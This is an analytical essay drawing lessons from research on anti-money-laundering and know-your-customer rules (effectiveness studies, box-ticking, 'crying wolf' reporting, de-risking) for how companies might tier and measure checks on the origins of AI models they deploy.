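Until somebody supervises model auditors, a deployer should rely less on outside checks in the stricter tiers. For light checks, it can accept a model-sharing site's information as it stands, because a mistake would do little harm. For standard checks, it could accept a host's or auditor's written report if the report names the base model and the exact version. For enhanced checks, it should get the underlying evidence and repeat part of the work, for example by running its own comparison with the stated base model. In every tier, the deployer must score the possible harm itself.

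A certificate would also be more trustworthy if the checker were liable for careless work. Leung and colleagues describe a draft United Nations model law for firms that verify identities online. Such a firm would have to pay for damage it caused by deliberately or carelessly failing in its duties. It would not have to compensate a subscriber who had used the service beyond limits that the firm had properly notified. An auditor of AI models could accept similar terms. If it certified that a file descended from Llama after carelessly skipping the comparison that would have shown it came from Qwen, it would pay for the resulting damage. If the certificate covered only the model's origin and a hospital treated it as proof that the model had no backdoors, the hospital would bear the loss.

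## Have know-your-customer rules reduced crime?

As far as anyone can tell, know-your-customer rules have probably not reduced crime by much. The best studies suggest that anti-money-laundering rules help the authorities find more laundering and push some criminal money out of the channels that banks watch. Nobody has shown that they lead to less drug trafficking, fraud or corruption. A company that vets AI models in the same way could likewise find plenty of problems without making its products any safer.

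### Why success is hard to measure

Money laundering only works if it stays hidden, so nobody knows how much of it there is. Researchers often repeat an estimate from a 1998 speech by the head of the International Monetary Fund that criminals launder 2% to 5% of the world's annual output. The range is so wide that laundering could fall by half, from 4% to 2%, and still be within it.

Detected cases are easier to count but hard to interpret. If the police find twice as many cases as last year, criminals may be laundering more, or the police may have got better at catching them. People also disagree about what the rules are for. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether they exist to fight laundering as an evil in itself or the crimes that produce the money. A rule could reduce laundering without reducing those crimes.

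FATF's evaluations of countries don't show whether the rules have reduced crime. Between 2004 and 2014, its assessors mostly graded whether each country's laws and procedures matched FATF's Recommendations. The next round added 11 ratings of effectiveness, but assessors still treat the number of suspicion reports as a sign of success, according to Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that FATF itself has found that strong compliance doesn't necessarily reduce illegal activity. Ferwerda (2018) notes that cost-benefit analyses are routine in most areas of policy but extremely rare for anti-money-laundering rules.

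Comparing strict countries with lax ones doesn't help much either. Rich countries tend to comply better and to have less crime, so the rules would look effective even if they did nothing. Researchers therefore look for cases where the rules tightened in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to crime.

### What happened after FATF's evaluations

*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, uses the timing of FATF's evaluations to study the rules' effects. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, in an order that it sets at the start of each round. More than 85% of the improvement in compliance comes in the three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, while the assessors are watching. The researchers matched each evaluated country with five others of similar income, population and past compliance that FATF wasn't evaluating at the time. They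 compared the two groups from two years before the evaluation to four years after it.

Evaluations increased detected money-laundering cases by 37% (31% in an earlier draft). Foreign direct investment, such as a company building a factory abroad, rose by 8%, while trade with other countries fell by 4%. The researchers suggest that long-term investors value a cleaner financial system, while traders, who make many small transactions, mostly notice the extra checks. Trade fell less where the evaluated country's rules became more like its trading partner's.

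Some of the lost trade may never have been real. Criminals can disguise dirty money as payment for exports by invoicing for more than the goods are worth, and trade fell mainly in categories that suit this trick. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, examines a harsher step, FATF's public "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the paper found little evidence of an effect on trade.

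The evaluations had no measurable effect on fraud, corruption, bribery, human trafficking, drug prices, overdoses or the number of people in drug treatment. Fracassi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the rules are useless. Four years may be too short for criminals to react, crime statistics are unreliable, and better detection can hide a fall in crime.

Crime may also have moved to countries with weaker controls. But if it had moved to the comparison countries, the evaluated countries would have looked better, so the lack of visible benefit is rather discouraging.

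The study can't separate the effect of customer checks from the effects of other changes countries make to satisfy FATF, including to courts, police powers and company registers. The researchers also accept that some of the extra laundering cases may come from governments enforcing existing laws more strictly while FATF is monitoring them.

### Where the money went

Two other studies track how money moved after Colombia tightened its rules in 2008, when it ordered financial institutions to adopt a system for managing the risk that criminals would use them to launder money. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams used earlier records of cocaine seizures to work out which municipalities had the most drug trafficking, then looked at what happened to bank deposits there.

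After the rule took effect, deposit growth was 1.2 percentage points lower in places where trafficking was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between municipalities), a drop of about 12% from its earlier average. The change became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases, so the rule seems to have had little effect until it was enforced.

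Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas then had less money to lend, and they cut lending even in municipalities with little or no drug trade. The researchers matched bank loans to the accounts of more than 20,000 firms. Among small firms, sales fell 9.3% more and borrowing fell 24.3% more at those whose banks were one standard deviation more exposed. Employment growth also slowed in the affected municipalities, especially in small firms.

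This is good evidence that a rule can keep drug money out of banks, but it doesn't show that traffickers earned any less. Slutzky and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that Colombia could produce 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, 31% more than a year earlier. Many things affect cocaine production, but the rule clearly hadn't put the traffickers out of business.

The second study concerns money that may have crossed a border. Around 2009, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and other Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules after reviews by FATF's Caribbean counterpart. In *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) looked for effects in the United States. They used leaked records, including the Panama Papers, to count each American county's links to companies and trusts in these places up to 2004.

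After the reforms, counties with more offshore links lost more of them, as the reformers would have hoped, but they also gained more businesses. Each additional standard deviation of exposure meant about 3% fewer offshore links than otherwise expected and 0.6% more businesses. The average county had 2,557 businesses and gained about eight.

Colella and colleagues think many of the new businesses were front companies, which sell real goods or services but also let criminals pass off dirty money as revenue. The growth was strongest among small firms, in industries prone to laundering and in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. Purchases of property without a mortgage also rose. The researchers roughly estimate that $7 billion moved into American front companies between 2008 and 2015, assuming each business was worth $295,000.

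The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since nobody checked whether any of the new businesses laundered money. Counties with many offshore links are mostly in big metropolitan areas, which may have recovered differently from the 2008 financial crisis, although the researchers adjusted for income, unemployment and statewide changes. The study also can't show how much of the offshore laundering stopped altogether. Still, a regulator who looked only at Bermuda would have seen a success and had no reason to count small businesses in Florida.

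### Do more reports lead to more convictions?

Supervisors can make banks report more. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. The inspected banks afterwards filed about 18% more suspicious transaction reports than similar banks that had no inspection. Almost all of the increase followed inspections that ended in disciplinary action, such as a reprimand or a fine.

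Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk in each report that banks file. After inspections, the numbers of reports it rated high-risk and low-risk rose by similar amounts. By this measure, banks didn't "cry wolf", the term economists use for their worry that banks would file worthless reports to protect themselves from punishment. The banks themselves, however, rated a larger share of their reports high-risk after an inspection. They may have become better at spotting crime, or they may have wanted to look diligent. The authorities didn't choose which banks to inspect at random, so differences that the researchers couldn't see may explain part of the result.

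Extra reports help only if somebody can use them. Jensen and colleagues compared reports filed from 2006 to 2014 with convictions up to 2016 in 28 EU countries. Reports per person rose by almost 240% on average in the eight years to 2014. By the end of the period, the average country was still convicting at most a few people per 100,000 inhabitants each year.

A country that collects more reports can't count on more convictions. Both numbers were rising over time, and once the researchers allowed for that common trend, they found no link between the two within countries. Without that adjustment, more reports seemed to lead to more convictions, with each extra report adding less than the one before.

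The study counts only convictions for money laundering, so it leaves out cases where a bank's report helps convict someone of another crime, such as selling drugs.

### How much criminal money do the authorities catch?

Ronald Pol has made perhaps the best-known case against the anti-money-laundering system. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), he asked whether it was the world's least effective policy experiment. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), governments recover about $3 billion, or 0.1%, of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, about a hundred times what governments recover. Pol also argued that after 30 years the system still lacked a proper measure of success.

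These figures are very uncertain. Fracassi and colleagues collected estimates of the share seized, which range from 0.1% to 1.1%. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* gives 1% to 2% of a $4 trillion criminal economy and attributes the figures to FATF. The cost estimates are also rough. Fracassi and colleagues put direct compliance costs at $200 billion to $400 billion a year, citing a survey published by LexisNexis, which sells compliance software.

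But the choice of estimate barely affects Pol's main point. If governments recovered 1.1% of $3 trillion, they would get $33 billion, far less than the lowest estimate of the cost. FATF itself said in November 2025 that governments appear to confiscate a very small share of criminal assets, and that more than 80% of jurisdictions had low or moderate effectiveness in recovering them.

The best reply is that seizures are the wrong measure, because anti-money-laundering rules may deter crimes that nobody can count. If so, laundering should have become harder, and professional launderers should be charging more. Levi and Reuter (2006) concluded in *Money Laundering* that the rules' effects on prices and on criminals' willingness to offend were known only through anecdotes. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, still found no evidence that laundering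 was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive.

The Colombian and Caribbean studies suggest that the rules do inconvenience some criminals, since they presumably preferred the method they abandoned. But the inconvenience can't have been very great if they simply opened a shop instead.

Another reply is that suspicion reports help the police. Nazzari and Reuter agree that the system aids enforcement against criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the American evidence Nazzari and Reuter review shows that reports often help investigators of drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details or confirming their suspicions. Pol's comparison of costs and recoveries leaves out this benefit, because imprisoning a trafficker may not recover any money. However, nobody has shown how much crime the reports prevent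 or whether the police could get similar evidence more cheaply.

Defenders could also say that governments and banks have never properly applied the rules. Nazzari and Reuter point out that the countries that pushed for the system left out important parts of it. The United States, for example, didn't extend the rules to lawyers and estate agents. Large banks have broken the rules repeatedly. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. Stricter application might produce better results, but the staff of a company that copied the rules would probably apply them imperfectly too.

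On balance, Pol is right that the authorities seize a trivial share of criminal money, but wrong to judge the system mainly by comparing that share with the system's costs. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are more moderate. They call the system expensive and seemingly far from effective, but accept that its effects are hard to measure. Reuter told Maryland Today that the results were "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" (*Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*).

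### Choosing a measure for model vetting

A company that vets AI models could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it checked 200 models in a year, found 30 with an undisclosed base model and rejected ten of them. Those figures wouldn't show that the company had avoided any harm. Some teams might have kept using the rejected models through personal accounts.

The company should therefore decide what would count as success before it starts. If it waits, it will be tempted to pick whichever number has gone up, probably the number of completed checks. Three measures seem practical.

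A bank can't know how much laundering it misses, but a company can test how well its vetting team detects hidden base models. Someone outside the team would submit renamed derivatives of other models alongside ordinary requests. If the team caught 14 out of 20, its detection rate would be 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company should also count how many honestly described models the team wrongly flagged, because a team that flagged everything would score 100%. The test measures only detection, and a determined seller might hide a base model better than a colleague would.

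The company could add up the money and working hours it lost to problems with the origins of models it had approved, such as a licence claim, a backdoor or a ban that forced it to replace a model quickly. It should count losses rather than problems found, because better checks will find more problems, just as FATF's evaluations led to more detected cases. Serious losses should be rare. A company with 25 models might have none in a typical year with or without vetting, so companies would need to pool their figures, perhaps through an industry body, and agree in advance which losses count.

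Every six months, the company could search its servers, network traffic and expense claims for AI models that nobody submitted for approval. If their share rose after the checks became stricter, some of the risk would have moved to models the company hadn't checked. The searches would miss some models, especially on employees' own phones, but the trend would still be informative if the company searched the same way each time.

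A large company could also learn whether the checks caused any improvement. FATF's timetable happened to give researchers a useful comparison, and a company could design a better one. With 30 teams, it could draw lots to choose 15 to start vetting this year, have the rest start next year, and compare the two groups' losses and use of unapproved models. High-risk deployments shouldn't have to wait, so the company would check those from the start and leave them out of the comparison. It would also need to record any projects that moved from a team with checks to a team without them, or it might think risk had fallen when it had only moved.

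## Why do risk-based checks turn into box-ticking?

A tiered system works only if staff look harder at the riskier cases. Banks have had to do this for years, but some of FATF's leaders think most don't. Marcus Pleyer, then FATF's president, complained in 2021 of "a basic tick-box approach", in which banks fill in the forms correctly without paying attention to the real risks. In 2019 David Lewis, FATF's executive secretary, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures FATF expects of banks. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes both men.

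### Twelve companies ask for a bank account

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, who also wrote *Global Shell Games*, tested how banks treat risky applicants (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021). They set up twelve shell companies in countries with very different reputations and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. They wrote to about 5,000 banks, including every head office on SWIFT's list, three times each, at least three months apart. They also wrote to about 7,000 intermediary firms that set up companies and help them get bank accounts.

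In each email, an assistant representing a small consultancy asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and which documents the bank would need. The researchers varied the company's home country and the amount of business it claimed, which was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Half of the emails also included one or more extra statements, for instance that the owner wanted to follow global standards or would not reveal their identity. Everything in the emails was true. The owner was one of the researchers, and the $30 million was the value of that researcher's recent grants.

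Banks replied to 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Most of the failures to reply probably had nothing to do with risk, because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry that the researchers sent beforehand. The researchers phoned 95 of these silent banks and couldn't get through to most of them.

The table shows how each warning sign changed the banks' behaviour. The baseline is an Australian or New Zealand company in the first four rows and an otherwise identical email in the last two.

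| Warning sign or reward | How the email showed it | Replies | Refusals | Banks asking for the owner's identity document | Banks offering an account without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist financing | Company or trust from Pakistan | Fewer | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Tax haven | Company from the British Virgin Islands or Seychelles | Fewer | No clear change | Fewer | No clear change |
| Corruption | Company from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
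| American company | Delaware or California | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Secrecy | The owner won't reveal their identity | Fewer, on weak evidence | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Larger business | Up to $30 million | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The rows for terrorist financing and secrecy matter most. If banks followed the risk-based approach, they would have asked these applicants for more proof. Instead, more banks refused them, and the share asking for the owner's identity document fell along with the share making careless offers. Findley and colleagues concluded that banks mostly just accept or reject customers and don't adjust how closely they check the ones they accept. A bank may be right to refuse a customer who insists on secrecy, but a tiered system also needs banks to keep talking to applicants and ask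 harder questions.

The effects were also much smaller than experts expected. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk. The working paper called banks "remarkably insensitive" to it. The published version is milder. The abstract in Findley and colleagues' replication data describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects, and as unresponsive to reward. *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's own summary of the article, says that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high- and low-risk customers, if they did so at all.

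Intermediaries reacted even less. Findley and colleagues give overall figures for 18,710 emails to these firms, including about 5,400 requests for shell companies. About 70% got no reply and 15% got a refusal. About 10% led to a request for identification, and 4% to 7%, depending on how the researchers counted, led to an offer that didn't require identification.

The experiment recorded only what banks asked for in an exchange of emails, and counted only whether they wanted the owner's identity document. A bank might have asked the Pakistani company about its source of wealth later, before opening the account. The results therefore show that banks' first demands hardly rise with the risk, but not whether their later demands do.

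### What British inspectors found in the files

The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank regulator, looked at those later stages in 35 visits to 27 banking groups and published its findings in June 2011. According to Clifford Chance's *FSA review of management of AML risk by Banks* (2011), more than half of the banks had failed to apply "meaningful" extra checks to high-risk customers, so they missed or didn't record damaging information about them. Around a third had dismissed serious allegations without reviewing them properly. Findley and colleagues note that some staff excused the missing checks by saying that a customer came "from a respectable family" or was "very nice".

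The regulator had chosen banks with a lot of risky business, so the failure rate may have been lower elsewhere. But these banks also had the most reason to have good procedures. Many of the weaknesses resembled those the regulator had found ten years earlier, when it investigated how banks had handled money linked to the Nigerian dictator Sani Abacha.

*Banks' management of high money-laundering risk situations*, from the regulator's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, lists the poor practices. Some banks gave risky countries low scores to avoid extra checks. Others used rating systems under which almost no customer could count as high-risk. Staff copied annual reviews from the year before, and some banks didn't rate their customers until shortly before an inspection.

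Several fines followed. JD Supra reports that Habib Bank had left Pakistan and Kenya off its list of high-risk countries because it had offices there. Guaranty Trust Bank's British arm paid a £525,000 fine in 2013. Comsure's *FCA fines bank for anti-money laundering failings* calls this a classic case of a firm not following its own procedures, or not documenting that it had.

TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 shows that the problem persists. American prosecutors said that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme appeared adequate on paper. But its automated system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions by value, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024.

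### Staff follow a script

Banks write manuals and checklists so that two employees will treat the same customer in the same way. An employee who decided on the spot which documents to ask for would be breaking the bank's rules. Findley and colleagues call such routines organisational scripts, in which staff sort each case into a standard type and give the standard response. The risk-based approach asks these employees to judge each customer individually, which the scripts are meant to prevent.

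Two findings from the experiment fit this explanation. Many replies clearly came from templates. Also, a bank that weighed risk against profit should have been keener on a company with $30 million of business than on one with $500,000, but the amount made no difference.

Scripts also tend to include the checks that are easiest to tick off. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't say the documents had to be the owner's, so a passport from the assistant who wrote the email might have been enough. Any employee can check that a passport copy is on file, but it is much harder to check that the person in the passport controls the company.

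But small intermediary firms responded to risk less than banks did, which counts against the script explanation. These firms have fewer rules and less bureaucracy, so the researchers expected them to find it easier to respond if scripts were the cause. Perhaps they had less to fear, since many of them have no supervisor.

Scripts also don't explain why British inspectors found some banks willing to take on very risky customers when the profits were large. This seems to conflict with the experiment, but the two findings may describe different employees. Someone answering a stranger's email probably gains nothing from the account, while a relationship manager with a rich client may have a bonus at stake.

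### Missing a launderer costs more than a useless report

A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a launderer, but reporting an innocent customer takes only some staff time, and the customer never finds out. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show what happens when governments punish only failures to report. In the model, fines can be too high as well as too low. Above a certain level, banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

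This example uses invented numbers that follow his formulas. A bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are money laundering. The bank's checks are right 90% of the time, so 90 of the criminal transfers look suspicious, and so do 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, it files 1,080 reports, and one in 12 is about a real launderer.

Suppose investigators have time to examine 600 transfers. In the model, they put more effort where laundering is more likely, so they examine 540 of the reported transfers and 60 of the others, and catch about 45 launderers. If the bank instead reports all 10,000 transfers, the reports don't help investigators decide which ones to examine. They have to spread their 600 examinations evenly and catch about six launderers, as many as they would if the bank had no checks at all.

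If the fine for missing a case of laundering is high enough, a bank will report even transfers that look innocent. Suppose a report costs $50 to prepare. A transfer that looks innocent has a 0.11% chance of being laundering, and investigators examine only 0.67% of the transfers that the bank doesn't report. The bank's chance of being fined for not reporting one of them is therefore about one in 133,000. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting costs the bank $7.50 on average, less than the cost of a report. With a fine of $10 million, it costs $75, so the bank reports everything. The bank switches to reporting everything at a fine of about $6.6 million. Very low fines don't work either, because the bank would then do better to skip the checks and pay an occasional fine.

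Takáts proposed smaller fines, and possibly a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing useless ones. He also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because investigators search harder for those and are more likely to catch a bank that fails to report.

The model exaggerates the damage in one way, because reports in it are a simple yes or no. Real reports include the bank's reasons for suspicion, so investigators can sort good reports from bad ones, as Italy's financial intelligence unit does when it rates them.

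The evidence is mixed. Takáts noted that in the United States fines and reports had risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen, though other changes in law enforcement could also explain the fall. Gara and colleagues found little sign that inspections in Italy led banks to cry wolf by filing needless reports. They also describe earlier research which found that switching to a risk-based approach improved the quality of reports in the Netherlands, where supervisors preferred to educate banks, but only increased their number in the United States, where supervisors relied on harsh sanctions.

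dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, just after it adopted the risk-based approach. They concluded that banks probably did file more mistaken reports, but that the system probably also missed fewer launderers and deterred more of them. They had to infer the number of missed launderers from their own model. Their study doesn't necessarily contradict Gara and colleagues, who measured the effect of an inspection and not the effect of the new approach.

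Banks seem to see no result from most of the suspicious activity reports they file. American institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. When the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018, the median institution had heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, said in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further, a share that hadn't changed since 2006. These figures understate how useful the reports are, because investigators also search old reports when a name comes up in a new case. But bank employees who hear nothing about most of their reports can't learn which of those were worth writing.

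### Inspectors can see only the paperwork

An inspector can check whether a customer's file contains a passport copy, a risk rating and a signature, but usually can't see whether the customer launders money or whether the person who signed thought carefully about the risk. Banks therefore have good reason to focus on the file. Rating customers just before an inspection helps a bank pass, even though late ratings don't help find criminals.

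In its review, the British regulator said that around a third of banks seemed willing to accept very high money-laundering risk as long as the immediate risk of damage to their reputation or trouble with the regulator was acceptable, according to a passage quoted by A-Team Insight.

Fines for breaking internal procedures may make box-ticking worse. They are easy to justify, because an inspector only has to compare the bank's files with its manual. But a demanding manual gives inspectors more breaches to find, so banks have a reason to write a less demanding one.

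Inspectors would learn more if employees told them what the files leave out. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) proposes paying whistleblowers from fines and recovered assets in severe, long-running cases.

### Would checks on AI models go the same way?

All three causes exist in companies that use AI. Their staff follow forms, a security lead is more likely to get into trouble for missing a backdoor than for asking too many questions, and an auditor can see a completed form more easily than a good decision.

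The documents that staff would rely on are often missing or incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University studied about 75,000 models on Hugging Face and found model cards for only 32,111 of them. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out limitations and evaluation. The largest companies aren't reliably better. Leading developers averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what they disclose. The index changed its criteria between those years, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

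A form that asks "Does the model have a card?" would get a yes for most well-known models, whether the card names every base model or gives only the model's size and licence. A useful form would ask which base model the card names and what evidence supports it, but an employee with 30 requests waiting will prefer the yes-or-no question.

Clifford Chance reports that British inspectors found many banks treating their checks on foreign banks as a "paper gathering exercise" and relying too much on an industry questionnaire of yes-or-no questions that banks send each other.

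Companies that buy software use similar questionnaires about security. RiskRecon, which sells automated security ratings as an alternative, surveyed 154 risk managers in 2020 and found that 84% of their organisations used questionnaires, but only 14% of the managers were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. RiskRecon had an interest in that result, but a supplier that wants the contract has an obvious reason to tick "yes", and the buyer rarely checks.

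The tiers would also invite the tricks that British inspectors found. In the earlier examples, the standard check took 12 hours and the enhanced check took 80. A project manager who gives a coding agent a harm score of 2 instead of 3 saves the company 68 hours, and the project starts two weeks sooner. The manager could do this without lying, by deciding that an employee "oversees" the agent even though that employee approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them. A company could spot this by looking at all its scores together. If its AI agents can change live systems but none has ever scored 3, the scoring is probably wrong.

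If the security team sets the scores, it may instead flag too much, because it gets the blame for missed problems while other departments bear the delays. Its warnings would then become as uninformative as the reports in Takáts's model. One possible remedy, modeled on Takáts's fee, is to give the security team a fixed budget of hours for enhanced checks, so that every doubtful flag uses up time the team might need for a serious one.

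### What might make model checks work better

Companies have more to lose from a bad AI model than banks have from a customer who launders money. In Takáts's economic model, the problem arises because the bank doesn't benefit when the authorities catch a launderer. But if a company's coding agent contains a backdoor, the company's own systems are at risk, and it may face a licence claim. The company should therefore want checks that work, even if nobody inspects them.

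This helps less than it seems to. Some of the harm falls on other people, such as the patients of a hospital that uses the scheduling software, and the employee who fills in the form doesn't bear the losses from the breach. Banks can also suffer badly from money laundering, as TD Bank's penalties show, yet TD Bank still failed to keep its monitoring up to date.

Software can also do some of the checks, such as checking hashes, looking for a conflict between two licences, or comparing weights overnight, and repetition doesn't make it less accurate. The British review offers some support for relying on checks like these. It found serious weaknesses wherever staff had to use judgement, but no major ones in the rules on bank transfers, which mostly require each payment message to contain the right details about the sender.

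But automation has the same weakness as a script if nobody reviews what it covers. TD Bank's monitoring was automatic, and it missed so much because the bank had left most kinds of transaction out of it. A company could scan every model file on its own servers and never notice that half of its AI use goes through outside providers. Software also can't score how much harm a deployment could do, and the tiered scheme depends on that score.

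The most promising answer is to test companies the way Findley and colleagues tested banks. A company could use the planted models suggested earlier to measure how many its staff detect. A supervisor could also test whether companies look harder when the risk is higher. It would offer them the same model without disclosing its base model, sometimes as a tool for sorting old documents and sometimes as an agent that installs code on live servers. It would then compare the share of companies that asked for the base model in each case. If the shares were about the same, the companies would be applying the same checks regardless of risk, however good their written policies looked.

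If 40% of companies asked about the base model in the low-risk case and 60% in the high-risk one, the supervisor would need about 100 tests of each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. No single company could run 200 tests on its staff without them noticing, but an industry body or regulator could spread the tests over many companies. Bank regulators would be well placed to go first, since their examiners already look at how banks choose suppliers.

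## Would strict checks shut out legitimate models and small developers?

Strict checks would probably shut out some legitimate models and small developers. Banks have often found it cheaper to drop a whole group of customers than to check each one, a practice known as de-risking. A company with many AI models to vet could do the same, for instance by approving three large developers and refusing everyone else.

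### Why a bank drops customers who have done nothing wrong

Suppose a bank earns $8,000 a year from the account of a small money-transfer firm that sends migrants' wages home. Because the firm handles cash and foreign payments, the bank does enhanced checks, which cost $6,000 a year. Even then, there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a criminal payment gets through and the bank is fined $50 million. That risk costs the bank an average of $5,000 a year. The bank therefore loses an average of $3,000 a year on the account and closes it, although the firm is very probably honest.

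A bigger money-transfer firm might bring in $80,000 a year. Even if it were twice as likely to cause a fine and cost $10,000 to check, the bank would still expect to make $60,000. The bank would therefore keep the riskier customer and drop the smaller, safer one, so "de-risking" is a slightly misleading name.

These figures are invented, but banks have described the same problem. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 91 banks, mostly in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa, about why foreign banks had stopped handling payments for them. The most common explanation, given by 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of extra checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% pointed to falling demand from their own customers. The respondents may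 have given these explanations to avoid admitting that their own controls were weak.

### Exporters whose banks lost their foreign links

The French bank BNP Paribas received an $8.9 billion fine in June 2014 for breaking American sanctions. Borchert and colleagues treat the fine as a turning point for correspondent banking, in which banks handle payments for banks in other countries. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs, so other banks had reason to reconsider how much a mistake might cost them.

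The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), an international body hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, counted the links between banks in different countries. Between 2011 and 2022, the number fell by 47% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 34% in Africa, 30% in Asia and 63% in Melanesia, the Pacific region that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea (CPMI, 2023). These are the latest official figures, because CPMI ended its annual series with the 2022 data.

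North America lost 19% of its correspondent banking links too, so de-risking of poor countries can't be the whole explanation. WOCCU's *Correspondent Banking Relationships Continue to Decline* reports that the number of links worldwide fell by 4% in 2020, but the volume of cross-border payments rose by 2% and their value by 7%. The IMF's *Recent Trends in Correspondent Banking Relationships* (2017) found that economic activity was largely unaffected, although a limited number of countries had become more fragile.

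Borchert and colleagues compared exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey whose main bank had lost a correspondent with similar firms whose bank hadn't. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a reprinted column by Borchert and De Haas, reports that after four years the affected firms were 19.8 percentage points less likely to be exporting and their export revenue was 57% lower. Some sold more at home instead, but many others laid off workers or closed. Small and young firms suffered most, partly because they found it hard to switch banks.

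The size of the effect is uncertain. The 2023 version compared firms in towns where a bank branch had lost a correspondent bank with firms in other towns, and estimated that the chance of exporting fell by 35 percentage points. But both methods showed large losses among firms that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

### Money-transfer firms and charities

In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many British money-transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, was the main company sending money to Somalia, and it had to go to court to keep its account open temporarily. Charities that work in conflict zones have similar trouble. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents such charities, found that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had problems with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and far fewer charities had lost an account.

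It is hard to say how much all this costs the people who need the money. Sending $200 abroad cost an average of $13, or 6.5%, in early 2025, according to *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025). Smets, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, said costs were higher in countries with fewer correspondent banks. But the average has fallen over time, even as links between banks have disappeared, and the fee also covers currency conversion and other expenses.

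Banks in the UK closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2016–17, according to a freedom-of-information request reported in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026). Criminals were presumably using many of these accounts, so the total isn't a count of honest customers who lost theirs.

### When small banks shrank and large ones grew

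Checks have fixed costs, such as software and specialist staff, which large banks can spread over more business. A LexisNexis survey put the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance at 0.83% of assets for small American banks and 0.08% for large ones. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) studies the effects of tougher American enforcement from late 2012, around the time HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. It compares counties the government had designated as major drug-trafficking areas with other counties, before and after the change.

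In the drug-trafficking areas, small banks cut back their branches and deposits, and large banks expanded. The total number of branches didn't change noticeably. Large banks made 14% more loans to small firms under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas, and total lending under the scheme held steady. The number of businesses rose by about 1% relative to other counties, and asking prices for homes rose by 5%. Mortgage defaults and crime didn't increase.

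So the customers seem to have done fairly well, unlike the small banks. Ağca and colleagues suggest that some of the banks that shrank had been poor lenders or had weak controls. They couldn't rule out that criminals bought some of the property, though prices rose more in poorer neighbourhoods, which fits better with easier access to loans. Higher house prices also hurt people who rent or want to buy, and pay and employment at small firms fell.

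Ağca and colleagues found that cash-heavy businesses shrank in the affected counties. This seems to contradict Colella and colleagues, who inferred that criminals were moving into American front companies. The two studies covered different reforms and counties, so both could be right.

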